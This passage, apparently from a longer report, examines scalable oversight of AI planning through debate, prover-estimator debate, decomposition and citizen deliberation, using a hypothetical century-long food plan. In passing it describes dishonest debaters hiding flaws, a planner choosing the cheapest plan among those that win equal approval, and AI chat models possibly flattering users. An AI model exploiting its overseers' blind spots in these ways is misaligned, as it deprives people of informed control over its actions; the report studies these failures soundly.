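The century plan could contain an argument like this. Suppose the planner supports its promise that nobody will go hungry with 10,000 statements, each saying that one of 100 regions will have enough food in one of the next 100 years. A critic who knows how harvests vary is sure some region will run short, but can't say where or when. If ten of the statements are false, a judge who checks twenty at random has about a 2% chance of finding one. An honest plan would look almost the same to this judge, with a long list of statements,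 a critic who suspects a mistake somewhere, and no mistake in the statements checked. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may be trustworthy only for arguments short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believe many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the *prover*, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the food example, the estimator could give every statement a 99.9% chance of being true. If the errors are independent, this leaves almost no chance that all 10,000 are true.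 The planner doesn't know which statements are false, so it can't show that the estimator has misjudged any particular one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can, on average, defeat a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power.

The new rules also reject some true arguments. A plan that needs 100 independent things to go right has a 90% chance of success if each has a 99.9% chance, but only a 37% chance if each has a 99% chance. An estimator could therefore make the plan look likely to fail by lowering every figure by less than a percentage point. For this reason, the proof guarantees success for an honest prover only if it can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. (The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in an early version's definition of stability.) A plan with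 five independent food sources, any three of which could feed the country, has a stable argument. It has a 99% chance of success if each source has a 90% chance of working, and still has a 97% chance if each has 85%. Rejecting everything else is cautious, but as with the ants' antifungal, it may mean refusing something people badly need.

### Judgment calls and shared errors

Irving has since become more doubtful about splitting, at least for some tasks. He and other UK AI Security Institute researchers wrote *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which considers how people could check AI-written research on whether the next AI is safe. Splitting such research produces some easy questions, such as whether a program ran correctly, but also some on which experts will still disagree, such as how much an experiment on one AI reveals about another.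 Bowkis and colleagues think splitting remains useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but consider it an open question how often that is true. In the century plan, somebody would have to judge how much ten years in one trial district reveals about a hundred years in a whole country, and splitting that question might not make it easier.

They also worry that errors in different parts may have a common cause. Suppose ten teams each study a different threat to the food supply, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly reporting that there is no danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if they all use the same climate model, and there is a 5% chance that a fault in it misleads every team, the chance is at least 5% no matter how many teams there are. Copies of one AI share their training, and human reviewers share biases,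 so shared errors seem likely. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods have no satisfactory way to account for these errors when recombining the parts. Voting among judges has the same limit, since it cancels only independent mistakes.

People who each understand one part can still provide useful evidence. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider questions with *K* possible answers, where each specialist can say only whether one particular answer is right. A cardiologist, for example, may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has. If an AI avoids the ruled-out answer in a share *q* of such cases, its estimated accuracy is

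(*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

With four possible answers and *q* at 90%, the AI is right about 70% of the time. This works because each question has one right answer before any specialist looks at it. But an engineer, a doctor and a plant scientist could each find nothing wrong with the century plan in their own field without anyone having judged whether the country should want it.

### When the parts do not add up

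The question about prime numbers was easy to split because the counts for the two halves add up to the count for the whole. Irving and colleagues say that debate can combine different considerations perfectly when a simple operation like addition is enough, but that otherwise it may give the wrong result. Addition may well not be enough for value questions.

Decision theorists have a precise account of when it is. Some parts of a plan are *preferentially independent* of the rest if a person's ranking of the options for those parts stays the same whatever happens in the rest. Imagine a woman who would accept the closure of her town's clinic in return for lower taxes if a bus still ran to the hospital, but not if the bus stopped. Her preferences about the clinic and taxes are not preferentially independent of the bus. A person's values are *separable*, in the strongest sense, if every group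 of parts is preferentially independent of all the others. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1960 that when at least three parts matter and some technical conditions hold, such a person ranks plans by a sum:

*V*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *v*₁(*x*₁) + … + *v*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Here *x*₁ is what happens in the first part of the plan and *v*₁ is how much that is worth to the person, and so on for the other parts. A different person could then score each part on a common scale, and a clerk could add up the scores. Without separability, someone scoring the clinic's closure would first need to know what happens to the bus.

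The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that many valuable things are *organic unities*, wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. His best-known example is the awareness of something beautiful. He thought a beautiful object has little value if nobody sees it, and awareness alone has little value, but someone's awareness of the beautiful object has a great deal. A market town may be similar, because it would no longer exist if its families, old buildings and Tuesday market all survived but in different places.

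### Forty small losses

Suppose a town council has 40 powers, such as setting school hours and choosing bus routes. The century plan moves all of them to a national planner, which would do every job a little better. A separate panel of citizens rules on each transfer. Each transfer is worth 1 point to the town in better services. Self-government is worth 100 points, but it ends if the council has fewer than ten powers, because nobody then bothers to stand for election.

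| Powers transferred | Better services | Self-government | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| 30 | 30 | 100 | 130 |
| 31 | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Each panel compares the first two rows and approves its transfer. The town ends up with 40 points instead of 100, although every panel fully understood its own question and answered it correctly. The panels might do well on a test of discrimination, because they would reject any single transfer that made the town worse off.

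It would help if the panels ruled one after another and kept count, because the thirty-first panel would see what was about to happen. But a real town has no such sharp limit. Its council would matter a little less each year, and each panel would compare the next transfer with the already weakened council.

As with an obfuscated argument, a critic can't point to the one step that does the harm. But an obfuscated argument contains a false step, whereas here the town really would be better off with any one of the transfers alone. The mistake is to conclude that it would be better off with all of them. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters sometimes made claims that were all true but misleading together, so they let the opponent challenge the conclusion drawn from them. In a debate about the town, the critic could say that the council will have nothing left to decide. The judge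 could confirm this by counting and then consider the loss of self-government directly. With amplification, the person who combines the answers could ask what powers the council would have left. Either method could catch the problem if somebody raised it.

Adding self-government to the list as a forty-first item would correct the sum, to 40 points gained and 100 lost, but someone would first have to consider the transfers together to see that it belonged there. Forty transfers make 780 pairs, 9,880 groups of three and about a trillion combinations in all, so people can't check every combination for a loss like this. They would need an AI critic to find the few that mattered, and it would need an accurate enough model of their values to detect a loss they had never thought to name. Moore's view suggests a further difficulty. If people value the way everything in the town belongs together,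 the forty-first item is the town itself, and they would still have to judge the whole.

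## Must a value question reduce to human-scale trade-offs before people can settle it?

Citizens can weigh only a few things at a time, whether they judge the century plan in parts or as a whole. An AI could therefore restate its questions as *human-scale trade-offs*, choices between a few goods and harms that a person can picture and compare. This might work for a proposed reservoir that would displace 400 families from a valley but give a city downstream water in dry summers. A value question is *compressible* if someone can restate it this way without losing anything that would change the answer. A stronger claim is that people can settle only compressible questions, and that asking them any other kind is a formality.

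### The argument and its premises

The case for the stronger claim runs as follows:

1. A ruling answers only the question that the person grasped.
2. A person can grasp only human-scale trade-offs.
3. Some value questions lose something decisive when anyone restates them as human-scale trade-offs.
4. So nobody ever really puts those questions to people, even if people hear them and answer.

The first premise seems right for rulings meant to express what someone values. A patient who tells her doctor to do whatever seems best permits more than she understands, but her answer is poor evidence of which treatment suits her. The second premise is less certain, since it leaves out people who answer a question without weighing goods against harms, for instance because they think the act in question is always wrong.

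*Population preferences for non-pharmaceutical interventions to control the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* describes a survey that reduced pandemic policy to trade-offs among public health, individual rights and the economy. The considerations included extra deaths, respondents' own risk of infection, and falls in national output and in their own income. Most people can picture a smaller income, but a family that cared most about holding a proper funeral could express this only if one of the listed considerations covered it.

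### When a summary is good enough

The third premise needs an exact definition of losing something decisive. Suppose a person decides on plans after reading only a summary of each. Let *V*(*p*) be how good plan *p* is by that person's own values, on a scale from 0 to 100. Two plans belong to the same group if the person would learn the same thing about both from their summaries. Let *e* be the largest difference in value between any two plans in the same group.

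The person rates each group at its midpoint, halfway between its best and worst plans. Write *m*(*p*) for the midpoint of the group that contains *p*. If the person picks *p* over *q* because its group has the higher rating, they lose at most *e*:

1. No plan is more than *e*/2 from its group's midpoint, so *V*(*p*) ≥ *m*(*p*) − *e*/2 and *m*(*q*) ≥ *V*(*q*) − *e*/2.
2. The person picked *p*, so *m*(*p*) ≥ *m*(*q*).
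3. Therefore *V*(*p*) ≥ *m*(*q*) − *e*/2 ≥ *V*(*q*) − *e*.

The topsoil example shows how this works with numbers.

| What the person takes in | Value of the plans that fit | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Farming moves indoors and food gets cheaper | 20 to 70 | 45 |
| Farming stays outdoors and food costs the same | 38 to 42 | 40 |

Here *e* is 50. The person chooses indoor farming and may get a plan worth 20 when they could have had one worth 42. If the summary also includes whether the old fields can ever grow crops again, the first group splits into plans worth 66 to 70, where they can, and plans worth 20 to 24, where they can't. No group now spans more than 4 points, so a person who chooses the higher-rated group can never end up with a plan more than 4 points worse than the best one available.

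Careful thought cannot make up for a large *e*. Suppose two plans with the same summary are worth 20 and 70, and leaving things as they are is worth 45. The person has to give both plans the same ruling. Approving loses 25 points if the actual plan is the one worth 20, and refusing loses 25 if it is the one worth 70. Rulings can therefore reliably match a person's values only if plans with the same summary have nearly the same value.

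The proof also assumes that the person knows roughly which plans fit the summary. Someone who reads that farming will move indoors may picture only the pleasant versions. If their ratings can be wrong by up to *r* points, they can lose as much as *e* + 2*r*. With the better summary, ratings that are off by up to 10 points raise the maximum loss from 4 points to 24.

A planner can make things worse, because it chooses which plan people get from a group that shares the same summary. Every plan in the group wins the same approval, so a planner that wants approval and low costs can pick the cheapest. If stripping the topsoil saves money, the country gets the plan worth 20, even though nobody has lied or wished it harm. A person who suspects this might rate each group by its worst plan and keep farming outdoors, since 38 is better than 20, but they would give up the chance of a plan worth 70.

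### A theory of what evaluators can tell apart

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) develops a related idea into a general theory of evaluation, mainly to work out what tests of an AI can establish. Mahran sorts everything an evaluator might see into cells, putting two things in the same cell if the evaluator can't tell them apart. Any conclusion the evaluator draws from what they perceive, including the verdict, must then be the same for everything in a cell. If a good plan and a bad plan share a cell, a reviewer will approve both or neither. The proof above also shows how much can be lost as a result.

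The theory also implies that evaluators can't find their own blind spots by honest reflection. A minister who sees two plans on different days and can't tell them apart will describe both the same way, so her description can't reveal that they differ. An approval looks the same whether or not the person giving it considered the topsoil. But Mahran notes that seeing both plans together is a new experience, and the minister might spot the difference then.

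Adding a reviewer helps only if they can distinguish between two plans that the existing reviewers can't tell apart. A soil scientist might help a panel of economists by noticing that two plans would affect the fields differently, while ten more economists might add nothing.

On this view, what matters is what a person takes in, which may be less than what is on the page. A reader might see in a summary that a plan will move 20 million people and respond just as they would to 2 million, treating the two plans as the same despite the different numbers.

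### Stakes that are too large

People often respond weakly to the size of what is at stake, which researchers call *scope insensitivity*. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) describes the best-known example. The researchers asked 1,205 people at two shopping malls near Atlanta how much they would pay to cover waste-oil ponds where migrating birds were dying. Some people read that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson, 1997) reports average answers of $80, $78 and $88, respectively. The median was $25 in every group.

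Exxon had commissioned the work after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when it might have had to pay damages based on surveys like this one. Carson, who defends such surveys, points out that respondents were also told what share of the bird population the covers would save. The shares ranged from "much less than 1%" to "about 2%", so the largest programme may not have seemed much better than the smallest. Carson still counts the study as evidence of insensitivity, provided one accepts a quick mall survey as reliable. In a smaller experiment with the same questionnaire, 87 people thought aloud as they answered. After Carson removed the two highest answers, the averages rose with the number of birds, from $54 to $62 to $88. People offered less than twice as much to save a hundred times as many birds.

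Chung (2025), in *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?*, cites a 2017 review in which 27 of 59 studies failed to show that separate groups of people would pay more for a larger amount of something they valued but didn't use. The other 32 did show this, but a study can do so even if payments rise far less than the amount does.

People show the same weakness when valuing human lives. In *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026) asked 25 people to imagine they were a British minister with up to £100,000 for each of several projects to prevent deaths from flooding. On average, they gave £13,175 to save one person in Britain, about £14,900 to save five (£2,972 each) and about £23,100 to save 32 (£721 each). Some participants may have been guessing what flood defences cost instead of valuing lives, but a minister who reasoned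 this way would badly undervalue the lives at risk in large disasters.

How people see numbers seems to affect their judgments. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* describes research on choices between products, which found that people can judge some features, almost always numerical ones, only by comparing two options side by side. In Chung's experiment, 246 people watched a nine-minute presentation about the Amazon rainforest, on video or in virtual reality. They then saw satellite views of two programmes, one protecting 20% of the forest and one protecting 50%, and valued both. In both formats, people valued the larger programme at about 1.7 times as much money for 2.5 times the area. This is reasonable if people think the first part of the forest matters most. But nobody valued the programmes from text alone, so the experiment can't show how much the pictures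 helped.

Comparison doesn't always solve the problem, since the imaginary ministers also valued projects of every size. Telling people to think about the amount of good done may not help either. *Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers* describes a test of such a reminder in eight stories about people who helped others. The reminder made readers like all the helpers slightly more in five of the stories, but it didn't reliably make them more sensitive to how much each had helped.

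### Common units and smaller questions

People can use arithmetic to make some comparisons they can't make by imagination. Health economists compare treatments by counting *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction. To set the fraction for a painful condition, a researcher might ask how many healthy years someone would accept in place of ten years with the pain. If the answer is seven, each year with the condition counts as 0.7.

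A treatment that gives 1,000 people two more years with this condition then produces 1,400 QALYs, while one that gives 200 people six more years in full health produces 1,200. People make a human-scale trade-off about one life, and someone else can do the multiplication, so nobody has to picture a thousand patients.

The same method could be applied to the century plan. Suppose the plan would move 20 million people out of their home towns and prevent 200,000 deaths from famine, which is 100 moves for every life saved. Most people can't imagine 20 million departures, but they can consider whether they would ask 100 people to leave home to save one person from starving.

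This smaller question keeps the ratio but leaves out anything that depends on the total. A market town survives if a hundred people leave, but if 20 million leave, every market town in the country might empty. As with the town council's forty powers, someone could accept each small trade and still reject the whole plan. QALYs have a similar limitation, because the total is the same whether ten people gain ten years each or a hundred people gain one. People who care how the years are shared out need to consider that separately.

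Large stakes can therefore often be scaled down, provided that somebody checks what appears or disappears only at full size. The scaled-down question about the towns would work much better with one more sentence explaining that the towns themselves would be gone.

### Stakes that are too new

A common unit helps when people know what one of something is worth but can't picture a million of them. But some plans might involve things nobody has a unit for. Suppose the enclosed farms eventually depend on artificial minds that may be able to suffer. Each mind can split into fifty copies for the harvest, and the copies merge again in the evening. The AI asks whether the country should create these minds.

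Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) assume that one person lives through the years being counted. If a mind can be copied, it is unclear whether fifty copies working for a day amount to fifty days of life or one, or whether merging them ends forty-nine lives. Asking about fewer minds doesn't help, because a single mind that can be copied and merged is as puzzling as a million. The same could be true of a new way for people to live, such as families who share one another's memories from birth.

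The summary condition compares the values of different plans, so it may not apply if people have no settled values concerning minds that split and merge. In that case *V* has no definite value for these plans, and nobody can calculate how much value a ruling might lose. People might also ask about something that doesn't exist. Conitzer gives the example of people who care what happens to ghosts. It is unclear how an AI that knows there are no ghosts should respect these people's wishes. "The same mind" could likewise be a poor description of something that splits every morning.

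For Conitzer, much depends on whether there are facts about right and wrong that hold regardless of what anyone thinks. If there are, a superintelligent AI might discover whether creating these minds is wrong, and people's rulings could be mistaken. But people might not accept the answer. Conitzer asks whether they would be willing to let humanity gradually die out if it turned out to be right to fill the universe with a particular kind of lizard. If there are no such facts, a ruling might create an answer, and it would be odd to call that ruling inaccurate.

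A question that is too new for people to settle today may become familiar over time. A country could create one such mind, then study it and talk to it for ten years before deciding whether to create a million. That would help only if the first one could exist safely and decently, which is part of the question.

### Who chooses the considerations?

One objection is that compression can't be neutral, because whoever chooses the considerations makes a value judgment before the ruling. The summary condition supports this objection. To know that plans with the same summary have nearly the same value, the summary's writer must already know something about *V*, which the ruling was supposed to reveal.

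However, whoever writes a summary doesn't need to know everything about *V*. It is enough to know that the topsoil might matter, without knowing how much anyone would give up to keep it. Citizens could also list what they care about before the writing starts, though their lists, like the designers', would have gaps.

People care about different things, so a value question can reduce to a human-scale trade-off for one person but not for another. Suppose ten groups of citizens each have three yes-or-no considerations that no other group shares. A single summary for everybody would need to cover all 30 considerations, which can combine in more than a billion ways. A summary for one group would need to cover only three, which can combine in eight ways. An AI could write a different summary for each group, but it would control what each group hears, and the groups would find it harder to discuss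 the question with one another.

This objection strengthens the argument. A short list of trade-offs may omit a consideration that would decide the question for some of the people judging it, and they might never find out.

### Goods that resist comparison

A different objection is that some choices don't reduce to a trade-off even when people understand them perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of a person who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equal either. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary would make the legal career better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to. Philosophers call such options *incommensurable*.

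Some philosophers reject this conclusion because they think either one career is better or the two are equal, and we don't know which. Others, including John Broome, reject it because they think "better" is vague in the way that "bald" is, so it can be indeterminate which career is better.

Ruth Chang argues that two things can be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be equally creative. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with one clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart can be compared with that last sculptor, and Chang thinks one small step up the series can't make comparison impossible. She concludes that Mozart must also be comparable with Michelangelo. In Cherwell's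 *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, she says that ethics, law and economics all wrongly assume that only the three usual relations exist.

The proof assumed that a person's values fit on a scale from 0 to 100, but if Raz or Chang is right, they don't always. An idea from Wlodek Rabinowicz, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, suggests a repair. He proposes that two options are on a par if it is reasonable to prefer either one. A person may then have several reasonable ways of valuing plans. If each can be written as numbers, the proof works for whichever one the person adopts. The person might lose more than *e* by another reasonable valuation, but that doesn't make the choice a mistake.

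Raz's example also counts against the second premise of the argument. The person can understand both careers and choose one without finding a common unit for music and law. Citizens could likewise understand what it would mean to keep the market towns or to have more secure food, find that neither is better, and still decide which they want for their country.

More facts wouldn't settle a choice between incommensurable options, which is a good reason to ask people, but an AI might not recognise such a choice. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that AI agents that optimise several objectives at once can't identify incommensurable options. Wang also thinks that keeping a human involved isn't enough to fix this in many settings. An AI that scored the towns at 61 and secure food at 62 might choose the food, and nobody would learn that there had been a question to put to people.

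### Rules that need no ranking

People can also decide on principles or prohibitions without ranking outcomes. A citizen might say that no plan may drive families out by making their town unliveable. She can then judge a plan from a summary that states whether it would do this, without knowing how many families there are or what food will cost in 2090. Citizens who choose a country's aims and leave the means to experts also avoid ranking every possible outcome.

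According to Carson, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested in the 1980s that people who answer surveys like the bird survey are expressing ideological values, not economic ones. Someone who thinks that companies shouldn't leave open ponds of oil where birds land might offer the same $25 to protect 2,000 birds as to protect 200,000. That answer makes little sense as a price per bird, but it is consistent with support for a rule against open oil ponds.

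Prohibitions have drawbacks that their supporters may not notice. A ban on driving families from their towns might seem obviously right, but if it kept people from preventing a famine, they might want to weigh numbers after all. Rules also depend on familiar words that may not clearly apply to new situations. The citizen may not have decided whether her ban covers building a new city so attractive that every young person leaves and the old town's last shop closes. A planner with the goal of emptying the towns would have good reason to look for a method that her wording allowed.

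Still, people can settle some questions without any trade-off by prohibiting something, even if it is too new to evaluate. For example, someone who can't say how good the life of a splitting mind would be can decide that nobody should create one until there is a reliable way to tell whether it suffers.

### "This is beyond me"

A person who can't grasp a question can say so, and the AI should then not treat their silence or a polite yes as approval. It could look for a better explanation, try a small version first, or leave that part of the plan out. A procedure that offers only "approve" and "refuse" would not record that the person didn't understand.

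People are most likely to give this answer when a question is obviously strange. Someone who hears about minds that merge every evening will probably realise that they don't know what to think. People are less likely to notice the difficulty when it comes from a large number. Those in the bird survey could name a sum without noticing that they might have named the same one for a hundred times as many birds. When something is left out, nothing alerts them to it. On Mahran's theory, if a citizen can't tell the plan that strips the topsoil from the one that doesn't, she has nothing to report, however honest and modest she is.

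Before asking a citizen for a ruling, the AI or its critics can sometimes check whether she is ready to give one by showing her two very different plans that both fit what she has understood. If she would approve one and refuse the other, she has learned that she isn't ready. But to find such a pair, somebody has to suspect what she might care about.

### A weaker version of the argument

The second premise is too strong, because people can choose between careers without measuring them in a common unit and forbid things without weighing them. It is easier to defend the weaker premise that many different plans will fit whatever people grasp, whether that is a trade-off, a rule or a picture of a way of life. If those plans have nearly the same value, a ruling can guide the AI well even though nobody has read the plan. But if their value differs greatly, people's approval of the whole group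 is weak evidence that they would want the particular plan they get.

Size alone usually doesn't prevent people from settling a question. They can use ratios and common units to understand much of the century plan's effect on food, money and health, as long as they also hear about losses that occur only at full scale. The argument is much more convincing for stakes that are too new. People who approve the splitting minds would be approving something they can't yet value, and shortening the description wouldn't fix that.

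Refusing them could also be a serious mistake, like refusing the ants' antifungal. But people can understand some of what waiting would mean, such as ten more years of farming with ordinary machines and the resulting increase in food prices. The AI could ask them whether they would accept this to find out more before they decide.

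## Can ordinary people settle technical value questions through deliberation?

Someone who says a question is beyond them may only need time, teaching and a chance to question experts. Since the 1980s, governments have offered these to groups of ordinary citizens, on subjects such as genetic engineering and assisted dying. Political scientists call such a group a *mini-public*. Organisers usually pick its members by lot, and the members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations.

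### The Danish consensus conference

Denmark's parliament set up the Danish Board of Technology in the mid-1980s to assess new technologies and encourage public debate about them. In 1987 the Board held its first *consensus conference*, on gene technology in industry and farming. Fixdal (1997) describes the format as a panel of 14 to 16 lay people who question experts on a controversial subject and write a consensus statement for policy-makers. A typical conference runs as follows:

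1. The organisers recruit people of different ages and backgrounds who have no professional stake in the subject.
2. Over two weekends, the panel learns the basics and writes its own questions.
3. The panel helps choose the experts.
4. The experts answer the questions in public, and the panel cross-examines them.
5. The panel withdraws to write its verdict. The experts may correct errors of fact but can't change the conclusions.
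6. The panel presents the verdict to the experts, politicians and the press.

Andersen and Jæger (1999) explain in *Scenario workshops and consensus conferences* that the panel sets the agenda, which gives it unusual control. When Britain first tried the method, on plant biotechnology, 16 lay people spent two weekends choosing seven questions. Times Higher Education reported that they then debated these with experts for three days in front of the public and the media.

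In 1992 a Danish panel considered genetic engineering in animals. It found the technique entirely unacceptable for creating new pets but ethical for developing a cancer treatment, and its conclusions influenced later legislation. To draw this line, members needed to know what the technique could achieve and what it would do to the animals. Experts could tell them both without teaching them how to insert a gene.

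The Board held more than 20 conferences between 1987 and 2011, according to Participedia, an online record of public participation. The government then dissolved the Board, and a private foundation took over its work.

A *citizens' assembly* is larger, often with 100 or more members. Organisers balance the draw so that members resemble the population in age, sex, region and education. The assembly usually meets over several months and votes on recommendations instead of agreeing on a single text. Its size makes it a better sample. Suppose 60% of a country would approve a proposal after studying it. A random panel of 15 would contain a majority in favour about 79% of the time, and a random assembly of 184 more than 99% of the time. But an assembly has less control over its agenda, because the government usually writes the question and the organisers choose most of the experts.

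### France's convention on the end of life

French law used to let doctors keep dying patients sedated until death but not help them to die. In September 2022 President Emmanuel Macron called for a citizens' convention on the subject, which the Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an official advisory body, organised. According to CESE's *Synthèse de la Convention citoyenne sur la fin de vie* (2023), 184 citizens met for nine three-day sessions between December 2022 and April 2023. The prime minister had asked them whether France's existing end-of-life arrangements suited the different situations people face or needed to change.

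Members heard from religious leaders and from French and foreign experts in law, medicine and other fields, including palliative-care doctors who opposed any change. On 19 February they voted on the main question. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that 84% thought the existing arrangements inadequate, and that 75% wanted to allow active assistance in dying while 19% did not.

They spent the remaining sessions on details. In the final count, 75.6% supported assistance in dying and 23.2% opposed it. About 40% of voters wanted to let patients choose between taking a lethal drug themselves and having a doctor give it, while about 28% wanted doctors to give it only in exceptional cases. *Draft law on assisted dying after citizens' assembly* reports that the convention also required patients to have received thorough support first and to be able to express their will. On 2 April, 92% of voters adopted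 the final report with its 67 recommendations. Many opponents of assisted dying must therefore have voted for a report whose main conclusion they rejected, probably because it also set out their reasons.

The votes on details seem to have been less coherent. Alliance VITA's *Citizens' Convention, 8th Session* reports that members had to score 19 competing sets of conditions from 1 to 5, which made it hard to tell what they preferred. It also reports that 57.8% backed assisted suicide for people who are unconscious or can't express themselves, which conflicts with the condition about expressing one's will. Alliance VITA campaigns against euthanasia, but its account is plausible because 184 people are unlikely to stay consistent across dozens of votes on linked questions. The town panels that gave away their council's powers one at a time had a similar problem.

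The government presented a bill in April 2024, but the debate had to start again after Macron dissolved the National Assembly that June. Xinhua's *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement une proposition de loi* (2026) reports that the Senate rejected the new text three times before the Assembly passed it on 15 July 2026, by 291 votes to 241. The Constitutional Council upheld it with some reservations in August, as RTL reported in *Une forme d'assistance au suicide sous conditions* (2026), and it became law that month.

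The law covers adults who have a serious, incurable and advanced illness, whose suffering is unbearable or resists treatment, and who can express a free and informed wish. A doctor decides on each request after consulting colleagues from several professions, and the patient must wait at least two days before confirming the request. 24matins' *Aide à mourir* (2026) explains that patients must take the drug themselves unless they are physically unable to, in which case a doctor or nurse may give it. Parliament therefore accepted the convention's main answer but chose a more restrictive model than most convention members who wanted change had preferred.

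The convention seems to have handled its main question well, but the question suited its members. Many had probably watched a relative die, and doctors could tell them what each option involved. Opinion polls had shown large majorities for a change in the law before the convention met, so we can't tell from the vote alone what 27 days of deliberation added.

### What people learn

If participants change their minds during an assembly, the cause might be the evidence, the news or answering the same questions twice. *Deliberative polls*, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, allow a better test of the cause. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes the method. A random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions competing experts and answers the survey again. Many polls also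 have a control group, which answers both surveys without deliberating.

Participants in deliberation learn facts and change their opinions. At the first deliberative poll, on crime, held in Manchester in 1994, the share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in western Europe rose from about half to about 80%. The share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%. In a series of polls that Texas electricity companies held in the late 1990s, the share willing to pay more for renewable energy rose on average from 52% to 84%.

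Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on how deliberation affected people's views of AI in public services, including its use in decisions about parole and where to settle refugees. Participants became more supportive overall as they learned more about these uses, according to the study, which appears in *Science and Technology*, a collection from Stanford's centre for research on democracy (CDDRL). The control group makes it more likely that deliberation caused the change, but it can't show whether the new opinions were better.

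How much people learn also depends on how broad the subject is. In 2020 the 108 members of Climate Assembly UK considered how Britain should stop adding to climate change by 2050. The subject was so broad that the organisers split them into three groups for much of the work, each studying only some of the topics. Stephen Elstub and colleagues argued in 2021 that this breadth limited what members could learn. The century plan would be far broader. Even large gains in knowledge, like patients' scores on comprehension tests, are little evidence of discrimination.

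### Private study and discussion

Deliberation may not require people to talk to one another. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied a citizens' jury in Queensland, Australia, that had to decide what to do about a controversial road through a rainforest. Its 12 members inspected the road, read background material and questioned witnesses, then discussed the options together. Goodin and Niemeyer measured the jurors' views before, between and after these stages, and found that most of the change happened before the formal discussion began. They concluded that much of deliberation takes place in people's own heads.

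One small jury can't settle the matter. Members also talked informally while they were learning, and people may study harder when they know they will have to defend their views. But Hewitt and colleagues' 2026 experiment also suggests that private study can change opinions a good deal. They had 4,088 Americans chat with an AI model, most of them about one of 12 topics from earlier deliberative polls and the rest about travel. The policy chats lasted ten minutes on average and, across 65 proposals, tended to move opinion in the same direction as the original polls, while the travel chats did not.

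Deliberating in groups during the polls had reduced the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but the AI chats left it about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, though they didn't test this. Discussion may therefore matter more for learning why other people object to a plan than for learning about the plan itself. A citizen who reads about the century plan alone might understand the food forecasts but never meet anyone whose family would have to leave a market town.

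### Asking only for social values

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments are worth paying for, tried to avoid asking ordinary people to make technical judgments. In 2002 it set up a Citizens Council of 30 people. NICE's chairman, Michael Rawlins, and the economist Anthony Culyer explained in 2004 that specialists would make scientific judgments, such as how far to trust a trial, while the Council would advise on social values, such as whether a patient's age should matter.

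The Council thought NICE should not give people priority because of their age, but could consider age where it affected how much a treatment would help or harm. In 2006 the Council considered the "rule of rescue", the wish to save an identifiable person in immediate danger even at a very high cost. Twenty-one of the 27 members present wanted NICE to allow for this in exceptional cases. NICE declined to adopt a separate rule, because money spent on one rescue cannot be spent on other patients.

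The members could advise on these questions without understanding any particular drug, and NICE could apply one answer to many decisions. But Celia Davies and colleagues, who observed the early meetings, wrote in *Citizens at the Centre* (2006) that members struggled with the abstract questions NICE first gave them.

Values can't always be separated neatly from technical findings. In 2011 NICE asked the Council how it should weigh health benefits that arrive far in the future. This is a value question, but the answer depends on how an economist's formula works. The formula reduces future benefits by a yearly rate, and a small change in that rate can decide whether a vaccine seems worth its price. Members could say that people living in fifty years matter just as much as people today without realising what rate that implied.

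### Genome editing and AI

More recent panels have considered technologies whose effects are less certain. In 2022 a British citizens' jury spent four days on whether doctors should ever be allowed to edit the genes of human embryos to prevent serious inherited disease. All 21 jurors had experience of genetic conditions in themselves or their families. Seventeen voted to ask the government to consider changing the law, and four voted against. Their experience helped them judge what it is like to live with such a disease, but it also made them unlike the general public.

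Many deliberations are now about AI. In October 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a poll on Colorado's law about algorithms that make decisions in areas such as hiring, housing and healthcare. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. In 2026, 40 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County in Washington state spent three weekends on how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

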